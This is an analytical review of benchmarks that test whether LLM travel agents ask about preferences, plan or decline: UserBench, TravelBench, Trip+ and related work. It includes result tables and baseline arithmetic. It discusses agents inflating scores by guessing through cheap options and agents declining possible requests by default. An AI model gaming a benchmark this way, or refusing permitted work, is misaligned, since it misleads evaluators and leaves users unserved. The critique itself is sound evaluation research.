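For each aspect, GPT-4o generated 18 options under human supervision. Three of them meet every preference the traveller has on that aspect, and the cheapest of the three is the best option. Another ten violate at least one preference. The last five are noise, such as a flight in the wrong direction. (One table lists "best" and "correct" options separately, as if there were 19 in all, but the appendix explains that the best option is one of the three correct ones.)

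### Searching, asking and answering

The agent has 20 turns. In each, it can search, message the traveller (which the paper calls an "action"), or answer by naming an option.

A search must name one aspect and give the right details, such as the city and dates. GPT-4o compares these with the correct details and rejects the search if any is missing or wrong. A valid search returns all the options for that aspect in one mixed list. Every fifth search ends in a system error to imitate unreliable websites.

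GPT-4o also plays the traveller. Before replying, it sorts the agent's message into one of four types.

| The agent's message | The traveller's reply |
|---|---|
| Specific question about something on which the traveller has a preference | One preference, as a hint |
| Specific question about anything else | No specific preference on that, or already mentioned |
| Vague question, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?" | A request to be more specific |
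| Ordinary conversation | A short, neutral remark |

If the agent goes three turns in a row without asking a question of the first type, the traveller volunteers a random remaining preference, again phrased as a hint. An agent that only makes small talk will therefore still receive some hints about preferences.

Each message from the agent draws out at most one preference, however many questions it contains. In one published conversation, Qwen3-32B asked about the hotel, the car and the restaurant all at once, with a dozen examples, and received a single hint that the traveller wanted parking. Combining questions would save a real customer time, but it gains the agent nothing here. The turn limit is also tight for the largest trips. Travel-444 has twelve preferences, so an agent needs twelve messages to draw them all out, plus three searches and three answers. That uses 18 of the 20 turns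 allowed, leaving two for mistakes.

The sorting is not always fair to the agent. In another published conversation, Claude-4-Sonnet asked four questions in one message, about connections, airlines, on-board amenities and checked bags, and got a hint. On the next turn it reworded the last three, and the traveller called the message too vague. Claude then asked only about checked bags. The traveller had no preference, so the question counted as a failed attempt, even though any travel agent would ask it.

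### One flight, from request to score

The paper uses a sample hint and three sample flights to show how UserBench scores an answer. A traveller wants to fly from New York to San Francisco as cheaply as possible. The agent searches with the right cities and date and receives 18 flights, including these three.

| Option | Route | Time | Fare | Business-class upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | via Los Angeles | 6 hours in the air, 2 on the ground | $400 | $250 |
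| F14 | direct | 6 hours | $350 | $150 |
| F10 | direct | 1,000 hours | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The agent can discard F10, which is noise, without knowing anything about the traveller. To choose among the rest, it asks whether the traveller would accept a layover. Because this is a specific question about a preference the traveller has, the reply contains a hint: the traveller keeps a tight schedule and likes "travel routes that minimize transit time". This is meant to convey "direct flights only", but a literal reader might take it to mean the shortest total journey, which could include a quick connection when the direct flight is slow.

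This traveller also wants business class, which affects the price comparison because UserBench adds the cost of any extra the traveller needs. With the upgrade, F14 costs $500 and F2 costs $650. A hypothetical direct flight with a $330 fare and a $200 upgrade would look cheaper than F14 but cost $30 more. An agent that never learns about business class could therefore choose a flight that meets every preference but is not the best one.

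The agent answers "F14", and the environment marks it at once. The best option earns 1.0, a correct but more expensive one 0.8, and anything else 0. The trip's score is the average over its aspects:

*S* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₘ) / *m*, where each *s*ⱼ is 1, 0.8 or 0.

If F14 is the cheapest of the three correct flights and the agent then picks an unsuitable hotel, the trip scores 0.5.

The agent would have earned the same marks for choosing F14 without asking anything. It would probably have chosen F14 over F2 anyway, because F14 is faster and cheaper. Other preferences are harder to guess. For example, the traveller in Claude's conversation was happy to change planes for the chance to see another airport.

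### What the other measures count

Alongside the score, Qian and colleagues report five measures.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Best exist rate | Share of aspects for which the agent's choices include the best option |
| Correct exist rate | Share of aspects for which they include any of the three correct options |
| Valid search attempts | Share of searches with the right details |
| Valid action attempts | Share of messages that ask specifically about a preference the traveller has |
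| Preferences elicited | Share of all the traveller's preferences that came out, actively or passively |

The rate of valid action attempts does not measure how sensible the agent's questions are. The 24 categories cover five aspects, an average of nearly five per aspect. If a traveller has preferences in two of the five hotel categories, an agent that asks one clear question about each category would have a valid rate of only 40%. The measure also does not account for how many questions the agent asks, so an agent that asks one valid question and stops scores 100%.

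The opening message in UserBench contains the details a search needs, but the agent isn't told which preferences the traveller has. Even a perfect interviewer would therefore have a lower rate of valid questions than of valid searches. This weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that understanding users is harder than using tools, which is based on the best models making valid searches around 80% of the time but valid attempts at a preference less than 30% of the time.

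### Results with one choice per aspect

In the main test, the agent may name only one option per aspect. Each model ran once, at a temperature of zero, which makes its output as repeatable as possible. The two random rows are calculations and do not come from the paper.

| Model | Score | Best | Correct | Valid searches | Valid actions | Preferences elicited | Of which by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
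| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 0.204 | 0.361 | 82.5% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.317 | 0.245 | 0.328 | 77.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.307 | 0.260 | 0.318 | 74.3% | 24.3% | 34.3% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 0.148 | 0.218 | 61.2% | 23.6% | 31.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.209 | 0.157 | 0.197 | 70.6% | 33.7% | 30.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.206 | 0.154 | 0.211 | 79.4% | 26.9% | 22.0% | 13.0% |
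| *Random pick, noise excluded* | 0.200 | 0.077 | 0.231 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.198 | 0.120 | 0.209 | 60.5% | 11.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.186 | 68.9% | 23.2% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.173 | 76.1% | 13.6% | 25.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.159 | 0.073 | 0.171 | 58.0% | 12.1% | 19.9% | 8.1% |
| *Random pick from all 18* | 0.144 | 0.056 | 0.167 | – | – | – | – |
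| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.080 | 83.6% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 11.2% |

A program that picks blindly from the 18 options hits the best one with probability 1/18 and one of the other two correct ones with probability 2/18. Its expected score is therefore

(1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8) / 18 = 0.144.

A program that knows nothing about the traveller can still discard the five noise options. If it then picks at random from the remaining 13, its expected score is 2.6/13 = 0.200. Only GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet clearly beat that, while the other eight models scored between 0.125 and 0.210.

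Those eight models were not necessarily guessing, though. The random program always sees a full list and always answers, while a real agent scores zero on an aspect if its searches fail or it runs out of turns. A model could understand several hints and lose those gains through bad searches. (Gemini-2.5-Flash's result is odd in another way, because its best and correct rates imply a score of about 0.07, not 0.125.)

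On one Travel-22 trip to Austin, DeepSeek-V3 searched for apartments and asked how many people were coming. The traveller wasn't sure. Without asking anything else, DeepSeek-V3 chose an apartment and then a car, both wrong, and tried to submit the same apartment again.

According to the paper's abstract, answers "fully align with all user intents only 20% of the time on average". This figure appears to be the average correct exist rate, which is 22%. If so, it measures single aspects of a trip, and the share of whole trips on which the agent got everything right would be lower.

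### Why Claude learned more but did not score higher

Claude elicited 34% of the preferences and GPT-4o 27%, yet GPT-4o had the higher score. Qian and colleagues see this as a gap between understanding preferences and using them to make decisions. That may be part of the reason, but the figures are also consistent with several more ordinary explanations.

The scores differ by only 0.022. With about 1,175 aspects in the test set, the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 0.02, so a new set of trips could easily reverse the order. When Claude chose correctly, it found the cheapest suitable option 82% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, but the scoring gives only 0.2 extra for that.

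The larger reason is that knowing a few more preferences helps very little until the agent knows nearly all of them. Suppose that an aspect has four preferences and that each of the ten wrong options violates exactly one of them, with the violations spread evenly. An agent that knows a fraction *f* of the preferences can rule out that fraction of the wrong options. If it picks at random from what is left, the chance of a correct choice is

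3 / (3 + 10(1 − *f*)).

| Preferences known, out of four | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 100% |

Putting in GPT-4o's 27% and Claude's 34% gives 29% and 31%. Even if both models understood every hint perfectly, Claude's extra questions would have added about two percentage points. Its weaker searching could easily cancel that out, since 74% of its searches were valid, compared with 82% of GPT-4o's. Real wrong options may violate several preferences at once, so each hint might rule out more of them. Learning the last preference helps far more than learning the first, as with the questions about party size, budget and cuisine in the made-up Chicago trip.

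A preference also counts as elicited once the traveller has given the hint, whether or not the agent understood it. In the Qwen3-32B conversation, the traveller remarked that hotels rated around 7 out of 10 tend to balance quality and price well. This could mean that any rating of at least 7 is acceptable, or that a hotel rated 9 should be avoided. The measures do not show whether an agent misread a hint, forgot it or failed to apply it to the list. A run that gave the agent all the preferences in plain words at the start would have shown how much of the loss comes from choosing badly.

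The elicitation total includes preferences that the traveller volunteered. Qwen3-8B elicited 28.9% of preferences, slightly more than GPT-4o, but the traveller volunteered more than half of those when the conversation stalled, and the model scored 0.180. Across the eleven models, score has a correlation of 0.66 with total elicitation and 0.93 with active elicitation (both calculated from the table). Models that asked more generally chose better, but this does not prove that asking caused the better choices, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both.

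### Results with several choices

In a second test, the agent may name several options for an aspect, one per turn, and UserBench counts the best of them.

| Model | Score | Best | Correct | Valid searches | Valid actions | Preferences elicited | Of which by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.652 | 0.725 | 86.0% | 37.9% | 15.1% | 13.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.673 | 0.604 | 0.685 | 80.4% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 28.8% |
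| Claude-4-Sonnet | 0.612 | 0.586 | 0.619 | 87.9% | 41.2% | 42.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.411 | 0.343 | 0.416 | 82.8% | 34.2% | 17.7% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.391 | 0.351 | 0.398 | 61.9% | 21.1% | 17.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.372 | 0.294 | 0.366 | 63.5% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.316 | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.283 | 0.227 | 0.294 | 81.5% | 24.9% | 20.2% | 10.5% |
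| Qwen3-14B | 0.258 | 0.204 | 0.249 | 71.5% | 35.1% | 26.2% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.252 | 61.4% | 12.2% | 26.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.147 | 0.186 | 69.8% | 23.3% | 20.3% | 8.0% |

The average score rises from 0.22 to 0.40. GPT-4o's score more than doubles, to 0.710, while the share of preferences it elicits falls from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues conclude that the higher scores come more often from guessing or covering many options than from understanding the traveller better.

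The arithmetic supports them. A program that discards the noise and makes five different random guesses per aspect finds a correct option 80% of the time and scores about 0.72 without asking anything. On a trip with two aspects, this takes ten answers and two searches, well within the 20 turns. (A four-aspect trip would exceed the limit.)

GPT-4o's guesses were probably not random. Five random guesses would include the best option only 38% of the time, but GPT-4o found it 65% of the time. In nine out of ten cases where it found a correct option, it also found the best one. An agent would produce this pattern by trying options in order of price, starting with the cheapest. The best option is by definition the cheapest correct one, so the agent would reach it before any other correct option. The environment also marks every answer immediately, so the agent can stop once it finds a correct option.

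An agent allowed several choices can work like a human assistant who books the cheapest hotel, hears that it was wrong, and books the next cheapest. The test then measures persistence as well as understanding, so scores with one choice are better evidence of whether an agent knows what the traveller wants.

### More preferences, more turns, more attempts

Qian and colleagues ran further tests with one choice per aspect to find out what makes the task hard. Scores fell when they added preferences to a fixed number of aspects, and generally rose when they spread a fixed number of preferences over more aspects. They infer that several preferences on one aspect overload the model's reasoning.

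There is a simpler reason to expect the same result. In the illustration above, an agent that knows one of four preferences has a 29% chance of choosing correctly. If the aspect has only two preferences, knowing one rules out half of the wrong options, and the chance is 38%. One good question therefore helps more when the aspect has fewer preferences, even if the agent's reasoning is never overloaded.

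Giving agents more turns did not reliably help, and it made some worse. Qian and colleagues found that longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic. This is a little surprising, because the traveller volunteers preferences when a conversation stalls, so extra turns should give even a passive agent more hints. Either the agents answered before using the extra turns, or they could not use the extra hints.

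Running a model several times on the same trip and keeping its best attempt raised the score, while the average attempt stayed level or got slightly worse. The paper presents this as a sign that the models depend on luck. Random guessing would produce the same pattern. A program that picks one of the 18 options at random is correct one time in six, but it has a 52% chance of being correct at least once in four independent attempts. The higher score would not help a traveller, who would not know which attempt was best.

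The test of timing is less convincing. It weights a successful answer at turn *i* by 1/(*i* + 1), so an answer at turn 2 is worth 1/3 and one at turn 8 is worth 1/9. An agent that delays its answer from turn 2 to turn 8 to ask questions must therefore become three times as accurate to get the same score. Qwen3-8B (0.039) scores slightly higher than Claude (0.038) on this measure, although Claude found a correct option for 32% of aspects and Qwen for only 19%.

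Qian and colleagues also report the average turn on which a model first answers successfully, and interpret small models' low averages as a sign of early guessing. But Gemini-2.5-Flash averages 0.927, and an agent has to search before it can see any options, so trips without a successful answer probably count as zero. If so, weak models have low averages because they fail more often, and the averages are poor evidence that they answer sooner.

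### Fewer wrong options

In the last test, the researchers removed five of the wrong or noise options from each list. The calculated rows show what random picking would score on the same lists.

| | 10 wrong, 5 noise | 10 wrong, 0 noise | 5 wrong, 5 noise | 8 wrong, 2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 0.344 | 0.360 | 0.350 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.223 | 0.271 | 0.249 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.241 | 0.224 |
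| Qwen3-14B | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| *Random pick* | 0.144 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| *Random pick, noise excluded* | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.236 |

The models gained little from a shorter list of options, and Qwen3-14B lost slightly in two of the three cases. According to Qian and colleagues, the gains are limited because many models guess instead of working out the preferences. But an agent that guesses should benefit the most. With five wrong options removed, a random picker that ignores noise goes from 0.200 to 0.325, a gain of 0.125, while GPT-4o gained only 0.020.

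It seems more likely that many of the zeros have little to do with the length of the list. An agent that gets no search results, or never submits an answer for the hotel, scores zero however few hotels there are. An agent that misreads a hint may also fail as long as one tempting wrong option remains. The paper does not report the share of aspects on which each model submitted an answer, which would help distinguish these cases. DeepSeek-V3 is a partial exception. Removing only the noise options raised its score by 0.048, almost as much as for a random picker, so it may have been choosing some of those absurd options.

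### Later models and changed set-ups

All the models in these tables date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Later papers have reused the trips with different simulated users, turn limits and scales. *UserRL* turned UserBench into a training environment called TravelGym, and *ACCORD* added preferences that are flexible or form late. GPT-4o-mini's scores on the trips show how much the set-up affects results.

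| Source | Simulated user | Turn limit | GPT-4o-mini | Other untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserBench, one choice | GPT-4o | 20 | 0.166 | GPT-4o 0.329, Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.317 |
| *UserRL* | GPT-4o | 16 | 0.098 | GPT-4o 0.364, Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.347 |
| *InfoPO* | GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0.596 | Gemini-3-Flash 0.574, GPT-4.1 0.554 |

The last row comes from *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training whose untrained baselines include newer models. GPT-4o-mini scores six times as high there as in *UserRL* and beats both GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. These results don't show that Gemini-3-Flash is better at eliciting preferences than GPT-4o was in 2025. The claim in *UserRL* that models do substantially worse in TravelGym than in the original UserBench is also doubtful. For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, it is true only of the scores with several choices. With one choice, both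 did slightly better in TravelGym.

In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on TravelGym, using a scale that runs to 2.4 and simulated travellers who have distinct personalities and disclose as little as they can. When the models asked questions in ordinary text, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.437 and GPT-5-mini scored 1.055. The scores rose to 1.676 and 1.552 when the researchers replaced the traveller with a cooperative planner that had no personality and supplied details objectively.

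GPT-5-mini chose much better when the traveller was forthcoming, and its score rose by almost half. For that model at least, much of the difficulty seems to be getting usable information from the traveller, though the two conditions differ in more than one way.

Ma and colleagues also let the agents send the traveller forms to fill in. Forms alone lowered the score in three of the four pairings of agent and simulated traveller. In two pairings, the researchers then had the model rewrite its own instructions on when to use text or a form, keeping only the changes that raised its score. The new instructions helped somewhat without further training. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 1.533, and GPT-5-mini, with a different simulated traveller, rose from 1.013 with text alone to 1.113.

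The closest evidence on stronger models comes from outside travel. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents on 130 smartphone tasks. Agents can infer some of the user's preferences from past activity but can learn others only by asking, with an average of 0.89 ask-only requirements per task.

| Model | Questions per task | Recall of needed questions | Ask-only requirements met | Inferable requirements met |
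|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.35 | 44.2% | 51.3% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 25.7% | 41.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 0.21 | 21.2% | 29.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 23.9% | 40.1% | 69.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.15 | 15.9% | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.08 | 10.6% | 21.1% | 67.5% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions but averaged only about one question for every three tasks. The two Claude models asked the most questions and met the most ask-only requirements, but models that asked more did not always meet more. Qwen 3.8-27B asked slightly more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro but met only 29% of these requirements, compared with 40% for Gemini. Every model met more of them than its questions seem to explain, as GPT-4o did when it found the right hotel without learning what the traveller wanted. Kimi K3 met 39% with a recall of 16%, presumably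 because some of its default choices suited the user.

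## TravelBench and Trip+: choosing whether to plan, ask or decline

Asking few questions is a fault only if the agent needed to ask more. Some requests are clear enough to carry out at once, and others are impossible whatever the traveller answers. TravelBench and Trip+ include both kinds, and the agent should plan the first without asking questions and decline the second. UserBench has neither, because all its travellers have hidden preferences and every list of options includes some that satisfy them.

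*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TravelBench, which uses real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map and navigation service. The paper's final version appeared at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent released Trip+ in June 2026.

### Real requests, hidden profiles

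The TravelBench requests come from Amap's logs for August to November 2025. After filtering and removing duplicates, the researchers had about 5,000, which they kept in the original wording, including hesitations. One driver, in translation, says "my car no power, I go charge a bit ah". Only some users want an itinerary. Many want a nearby place, a route or a comparison of options, so a useful question is as likely to be about which station a driver means as about cuisine.

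The agent receives the request, the user's location and any navigation in progress. GPT-4.1 plays the user. It also gets a plain statement of what the user wants and a user profile that the agent never sees. The profiles combine real preferences with invented details such as family structure. A language model replaced specific addresses with types of place to protect privacy. One profile describes a married father from Shijiazhuang who drives almost everywhere, eats halal food and skewers, and stays in budget chain hotels.

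According to Cheng and colleagues, the simulated user reveals preferences only when the agent asks, so there should be no passive elicitation, unlike in UserBench. But one of their sample conversations breaks this rule. A user wants a trip planned from Foshan to Dali, and the agent looks up trains and flights, then asks how many days the user will stay. The user replies that they want to drive and not fly, although the agent hadn't asked about transport. A real customer would probably do the same, but when the simulated user volunteers a preference, a suitable plan doesn't prove that the agent asked the right question.

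The agent has ten tools, which return stored results from about 200,000 real calls. If a call has no exact match, a language model imitates the tool using similar calls as examples. In the multi-turn tasks, only 23% to 47% of calls by the four models checked had an exact match. The imitation seems to have little effect on scores, since GPT-5.1 scored 75.04 with this setup and 74.93 with live tools.

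### Sorting the requests into three groups

Three language models (GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Qwen-Plus) first classified each user message as solvable or unsolvable by the agent. Some messages were unsolvable because no tool could do the task, such as setting a reminder. Others lacked essential information, such as "go to that mall" when nobody had mentioned a mall, or contained no request, such as a complaint about the navigation. The researchers kept a message as unsolvable if all three models classified it that way, and discarded it if only one or two did. They also removed ambiguous cases by hand, which left 100 unsolvable tasks.

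Cheng and colleagues sorted the solvable requests by running each one as a conversation six times, three times with GPT-5.1 and three times with Gemini 3 Flash. A request counted as multi-turn if the model asked a question in all six runs, and as single-turn if at least four runs finished without a question. They discarded the rest, then chose 500 varied requests for each group.

The instructions to the agent depend on the group.

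| Group | Tasks | Asking questions | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 500 | forbidden | not offered |
| Multi-turn | 500 | allowed under strict conditions | not offered |
| Unsolvable | 100 | forbidden | required, with a fixed "unsolved" tag |

The agent therefore never chooses freely between planning, asking and declining, because the researchers narrow its options when they pick the prompt. For example, the natural reply to "Go to that mall" is "Which mall?", but the agent may not ask and scores only if it declines. TravelBench measures whether a model can plan alone, converse and decline, each under its own instructions, but not whether it can tell which of the three a new request needs.

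### The scoring formula

An unsolvable task earns a point if the agent's first response contains the tag. For the other groups, Gemini 3 Flash acts as a model judge and gives marks from 1 to 5 for planning and tool use, for extracting information accurately, and for presentation. Multi-turn tasks get a fourth mark for user interaction. With *d* marks *r*₁ to *r*_d, the score for a task is

*S* = [((*r*₁ + … + *r*_d) / *d* − 1) / 4] × (*m* / 5) × (1 − *E* / *N*).

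The part in square brackets rescales the average mark to between 0 and 1. For the factor *m*/5, a model checks in a second judging step whether the marks were too generous and gives a rating *m* from 1 to 5. In the last factor, *E* is the number of invalid tool calls and *N* is the total number of calls.

Suppose an agent scores 5 for information and presentation but 3 for planning and interaction. The average is 4, which rescales to 0.75. If the second check finds nothing wrong and one tool call in ten is invalid, the final score is 0.75 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.675, or 67.5 out of 100.

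The second check lowered the score of only 3.3% of 1,500 conversations by GPT-5.1, mostly for invented facts that the first judge had missed. Tool errors can lower scores much more, and they account for most of the drop in MiniMax-M2's multi-turn score from 78.4 to 66.8. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three groups' scores, so one unsolvable task counts as much as five tasks from the other groups.

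### Good planners that rarely decline

| Model | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Unsolvable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.8 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 50.0 | 61.6 | 94.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 57.5 | 73.5 | 51.7 | 60.9 |
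| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 35.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 90.3 | 33.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores highest on the solvable tasks but attempts about half of the impossible ones. Kimi-K2-0925 declines 94% of the impossible requests but scores only 50.0 in conversation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that recognising an impossible request and completing a complex one are separate abilities.

However, the unsolvable score covers only impossible requests, so it doesn't penalize an agent for declining possible ones. A program that always printed the tag would score 100 on this group and beat every model. If it scored zero on everything else, its overall score would be 33.3, almost the same as Llama-3.2-3B's. The Llama model may be cautious, as the researchers suggest, but its unsolvable score of 90.3 doesn't show that it can tell possible requests from impossible ones. The same doubt applies,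 less strongly, to Kimi-K2-0925.

A request was included in the unsolvable group only if GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Qwen-Plus had all labelled it unsolvable. Yet when the same models worked as agents, GPT-5.1 declined 80.0% of these requests, Qwen-Plus 83.7% and Qwen3-235B-Thinking just 51.7%. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had labelled all 100 requests unsolvable, but as an agent it tried to carry out nearly half of them. *Knowing but Not Showing* found a similar gap between judging a query ambiguous and asking about it. The comparison between labelling and acting isn't clean, because the prompts differed and the labelling prompt included worked examples and the user's profile. Still, it suggests that many failures to decline come from what a model does by default when given a task, rather than from an inability to recognise that the task is impossible.

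### Which failures to ask can the selection reveal?

The multi-turn rule is strict because all six trial runs must ask a question. If each run does so independently with probability *q*, the request enters the multi-turn group with probability *q*⁶. The table shows where requests would end up under Cheng and colleagues' rules.

| Chance that a run asks | Multi-turn | Discarded | Single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
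| 10% | about 0% | 2% | 98% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 25% | 74% |
| 50% | 2% | 64% | 34% |
| 70% | 12% | 81% | 7% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% | 0.1% |

A request that prompts a question in seven runs out of ten has only a 12% chance of becoming a multi-turn task. The multi-turn tasks are therefore mostly requests that make both models ask nearly every time. The researchers discarded most of the requests that models ask about in some runs but not others, which are the ones where deciding whether to ask is hardest.

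The group can still identify a model that goes ahead without asking where GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash always asked. There is some sign that this happens. Across four of the tested models, requests averaged 2.5 user turns, but at least one request averaged only 1.25. In the labelling, a count of 1 meant the agent asked nothing. If the same counting applies here, at most a quarter of the runs on that request included a question.

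The selection cannot reveal a gap that both labelling models miss. Suppose a traveller who eats only halal food asks for a dinner stop, and both models suggest a restaurant without asking about food. The request then becomes a single-turn task, in which the profile plays no part and agents are not allowed to ask about food. The benchmark therefore treats the models' shared failure as correct behaviour. The selection also cannot be used to judge GPT-5.1 itself, since a request could enter the multi-turn group only if GPT-5.1 had asked about it three times out of three.

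The instructions make such omissions more likely. In the multi-turn tasks, the agent may ask only if the result would otherwise be unusable or probably wrong and neither the context nor a reasonable default can fill the gap. It must not bring up budget or taste to improve the experience unless they directly determine the result. These rules are sensible for a navigation app whose users may be driving. But the labelling runs used the same prompt, so tasks in the multi-turn group tend to have gaps that block completion, and many of the preferences in the profiles can be missing without blocking anything.

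Three annotators reviewed 100 requests from each group, and a majority agreed with 95 of the multi-turn labels and 97 of the single-turn ones. However, they judged whether the user's intent was clear and complete. "Find me somewhere for dinner nearby" meets that standard without revealing whether the user eats pork. The check therefore confirms that the multi-turn requests have visible gaps, but not that the single-turn requests have no hidden ones. Researchers could look for hidden gaps by running each request with and without the profile and seeing whether the profile leads to a more suitable answer.

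### What the mark for user interaction adds

The fourth mark is meant to measure how well the agent asks questions. The judge considers whether each question was necessary and specific, whether a tool could have answered it, and whether the agent asked for several missing details in one question. The last criterion corrects a flaw in UserBench, where combining questions gains the agent nothing.

But the scale mostly measures whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions and digressions. The lowest ratings describe agents that ask too much, ask about things they could look up, or stray from the task. None of the five levels clearly describes an agent that should have asked and didn't. The general definition covers this case, and the judge sometimes applies it. In the Foshan conversation, the agent assumed the user would leave that day instead of asking, and it received 3 out of 5 for both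 planning and interaction.

An agent can easily forget to ask for a departure time, but a judge will readily notice the omission because any driving plan needs one. Like Collaborative Gym's annotators, the judge can't spot a missed question about a personal preference that nobody mentioned, because its prompt includes the request, the context, the tools and the conversation, but not the user's profile. TravelBench stores a profile for every multi-turn task, which is the information needed to solve this, but doesn't use it in scoring.

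The interaction mark also has limited weight. An agent with the lowest possible interaction mark and full marks for everything else would average 4 out of 5 and score 75, higher than every tested model except DeepSeek-V3.2. In practice, a missed question would often lower the planning mark too, as it did in the Foshan case. Cheng and colleagues report only the combined multi-turn score in their main results, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek-V3.2's 82.8 comes from good questions or good searches.

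The judge seems about as reliable as human annotators. On 100 conversations by GPT-5.1, its marks differed from the annotators' by 0.52 points on average, while the annotators differed from their own median by 0.48. This shows that people reading the same transcript would give similar marks, but neither they nor the judge could see the unspoken preferences.

### Trip+: the response type comes first

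*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a single set of instructions that covers planning, asking and declining, and the agent has to choose one of the three at every turn. The benchmark has 153 conversations with 570 user messages about trips between 40 Chinese cities. The agent sees a user profile from the start, based on one of 11 templates, such as a honeymoon couple or a three-generation family. The profile covers the travel party, usual budget, mobility, preferred pace, interests and dislikes.

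The hidden part is an answer key for each turn, which Chen and colleagues call the hidden state:

*s*ₜ = (*m*ₜ, *H*ₜ, *Q*ₜ, *E*ₜ).

Here *m*ₜ is the correct type of response at turn *t*, *H*ₜ the hard constraints in force, *Q*ₜ the soft preferences that follow from the profile, and *E*ₜ conditions such as rain or a closed attraction. The three lists carry over from turn to turn. For the hard constraints,

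*H*ₜ = (*H*ₜ₋₁ ∪ additions) \ removals,

so a requirement stays in force until the traveller changes or cancels it. In one conversation, a couple flying from Beijing to Shenzhen want the highest-rated hotel and a total cost of 5,400 to 7,200 yuan. They then ask to add a botanical garden on the third day. The garden joins *H*, while the hotel and the budget remain. An agent that makes room for the garden by moving them to a worse hotel has met the new request but broken an old one.

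Before looking at any plan, the scoring program checks whether the agent chose the right type of response.

| Correct response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | by default, including for ordinary changes | the traveller adds a child to the party or reports rain |
| Clarification | the change has no clear target, or it conflicts with an earlier requirement or the profile and the traveller hasn't set a priority | "change the restaurant", with no day or meal |
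| No solution | the constraints are clear, the tools show that they can't all be met, and the traveller has agreed to a direct refusal | a fixed date and a budget below the cheapest route |

If the agent chooses the wrong type of response, the program records an error and skips the checks of plan quality, so the agent can't earn marks for a good itinerary when it should have asked a question. The agent may decline only with the traveller's permission. Otherwise, it must ask which constraint the traveller would relax.

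The agent's prompt contains all these rules, including a list of details not to ask about, such as the choice between similar hotels. The check therefore measures how well a model applies a given policy on asking, rather than the quality of its own judgement. A travel company would presumably write such a policy too, so this is closer to how it would deploy an agent.

As in Ask-before-Plan, Chen and colleagues wrote the traveller's messages in advance, but here the agent's own replies stay in the conversation. If the agent changes the wrong day's dinner instead of asking, it loses the mark for that turn but still gets the missing detail in the next scripted message.

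### Response accuracy and what follows it

The table gives each model's response accuracy, which is the share of turns where the model gave the right type of response. Request fulfilment is the share of new or changed requirements that the response meets.

| Model | Response accuracy | Request fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Hy3-preview | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
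| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.79 | 0.67 |
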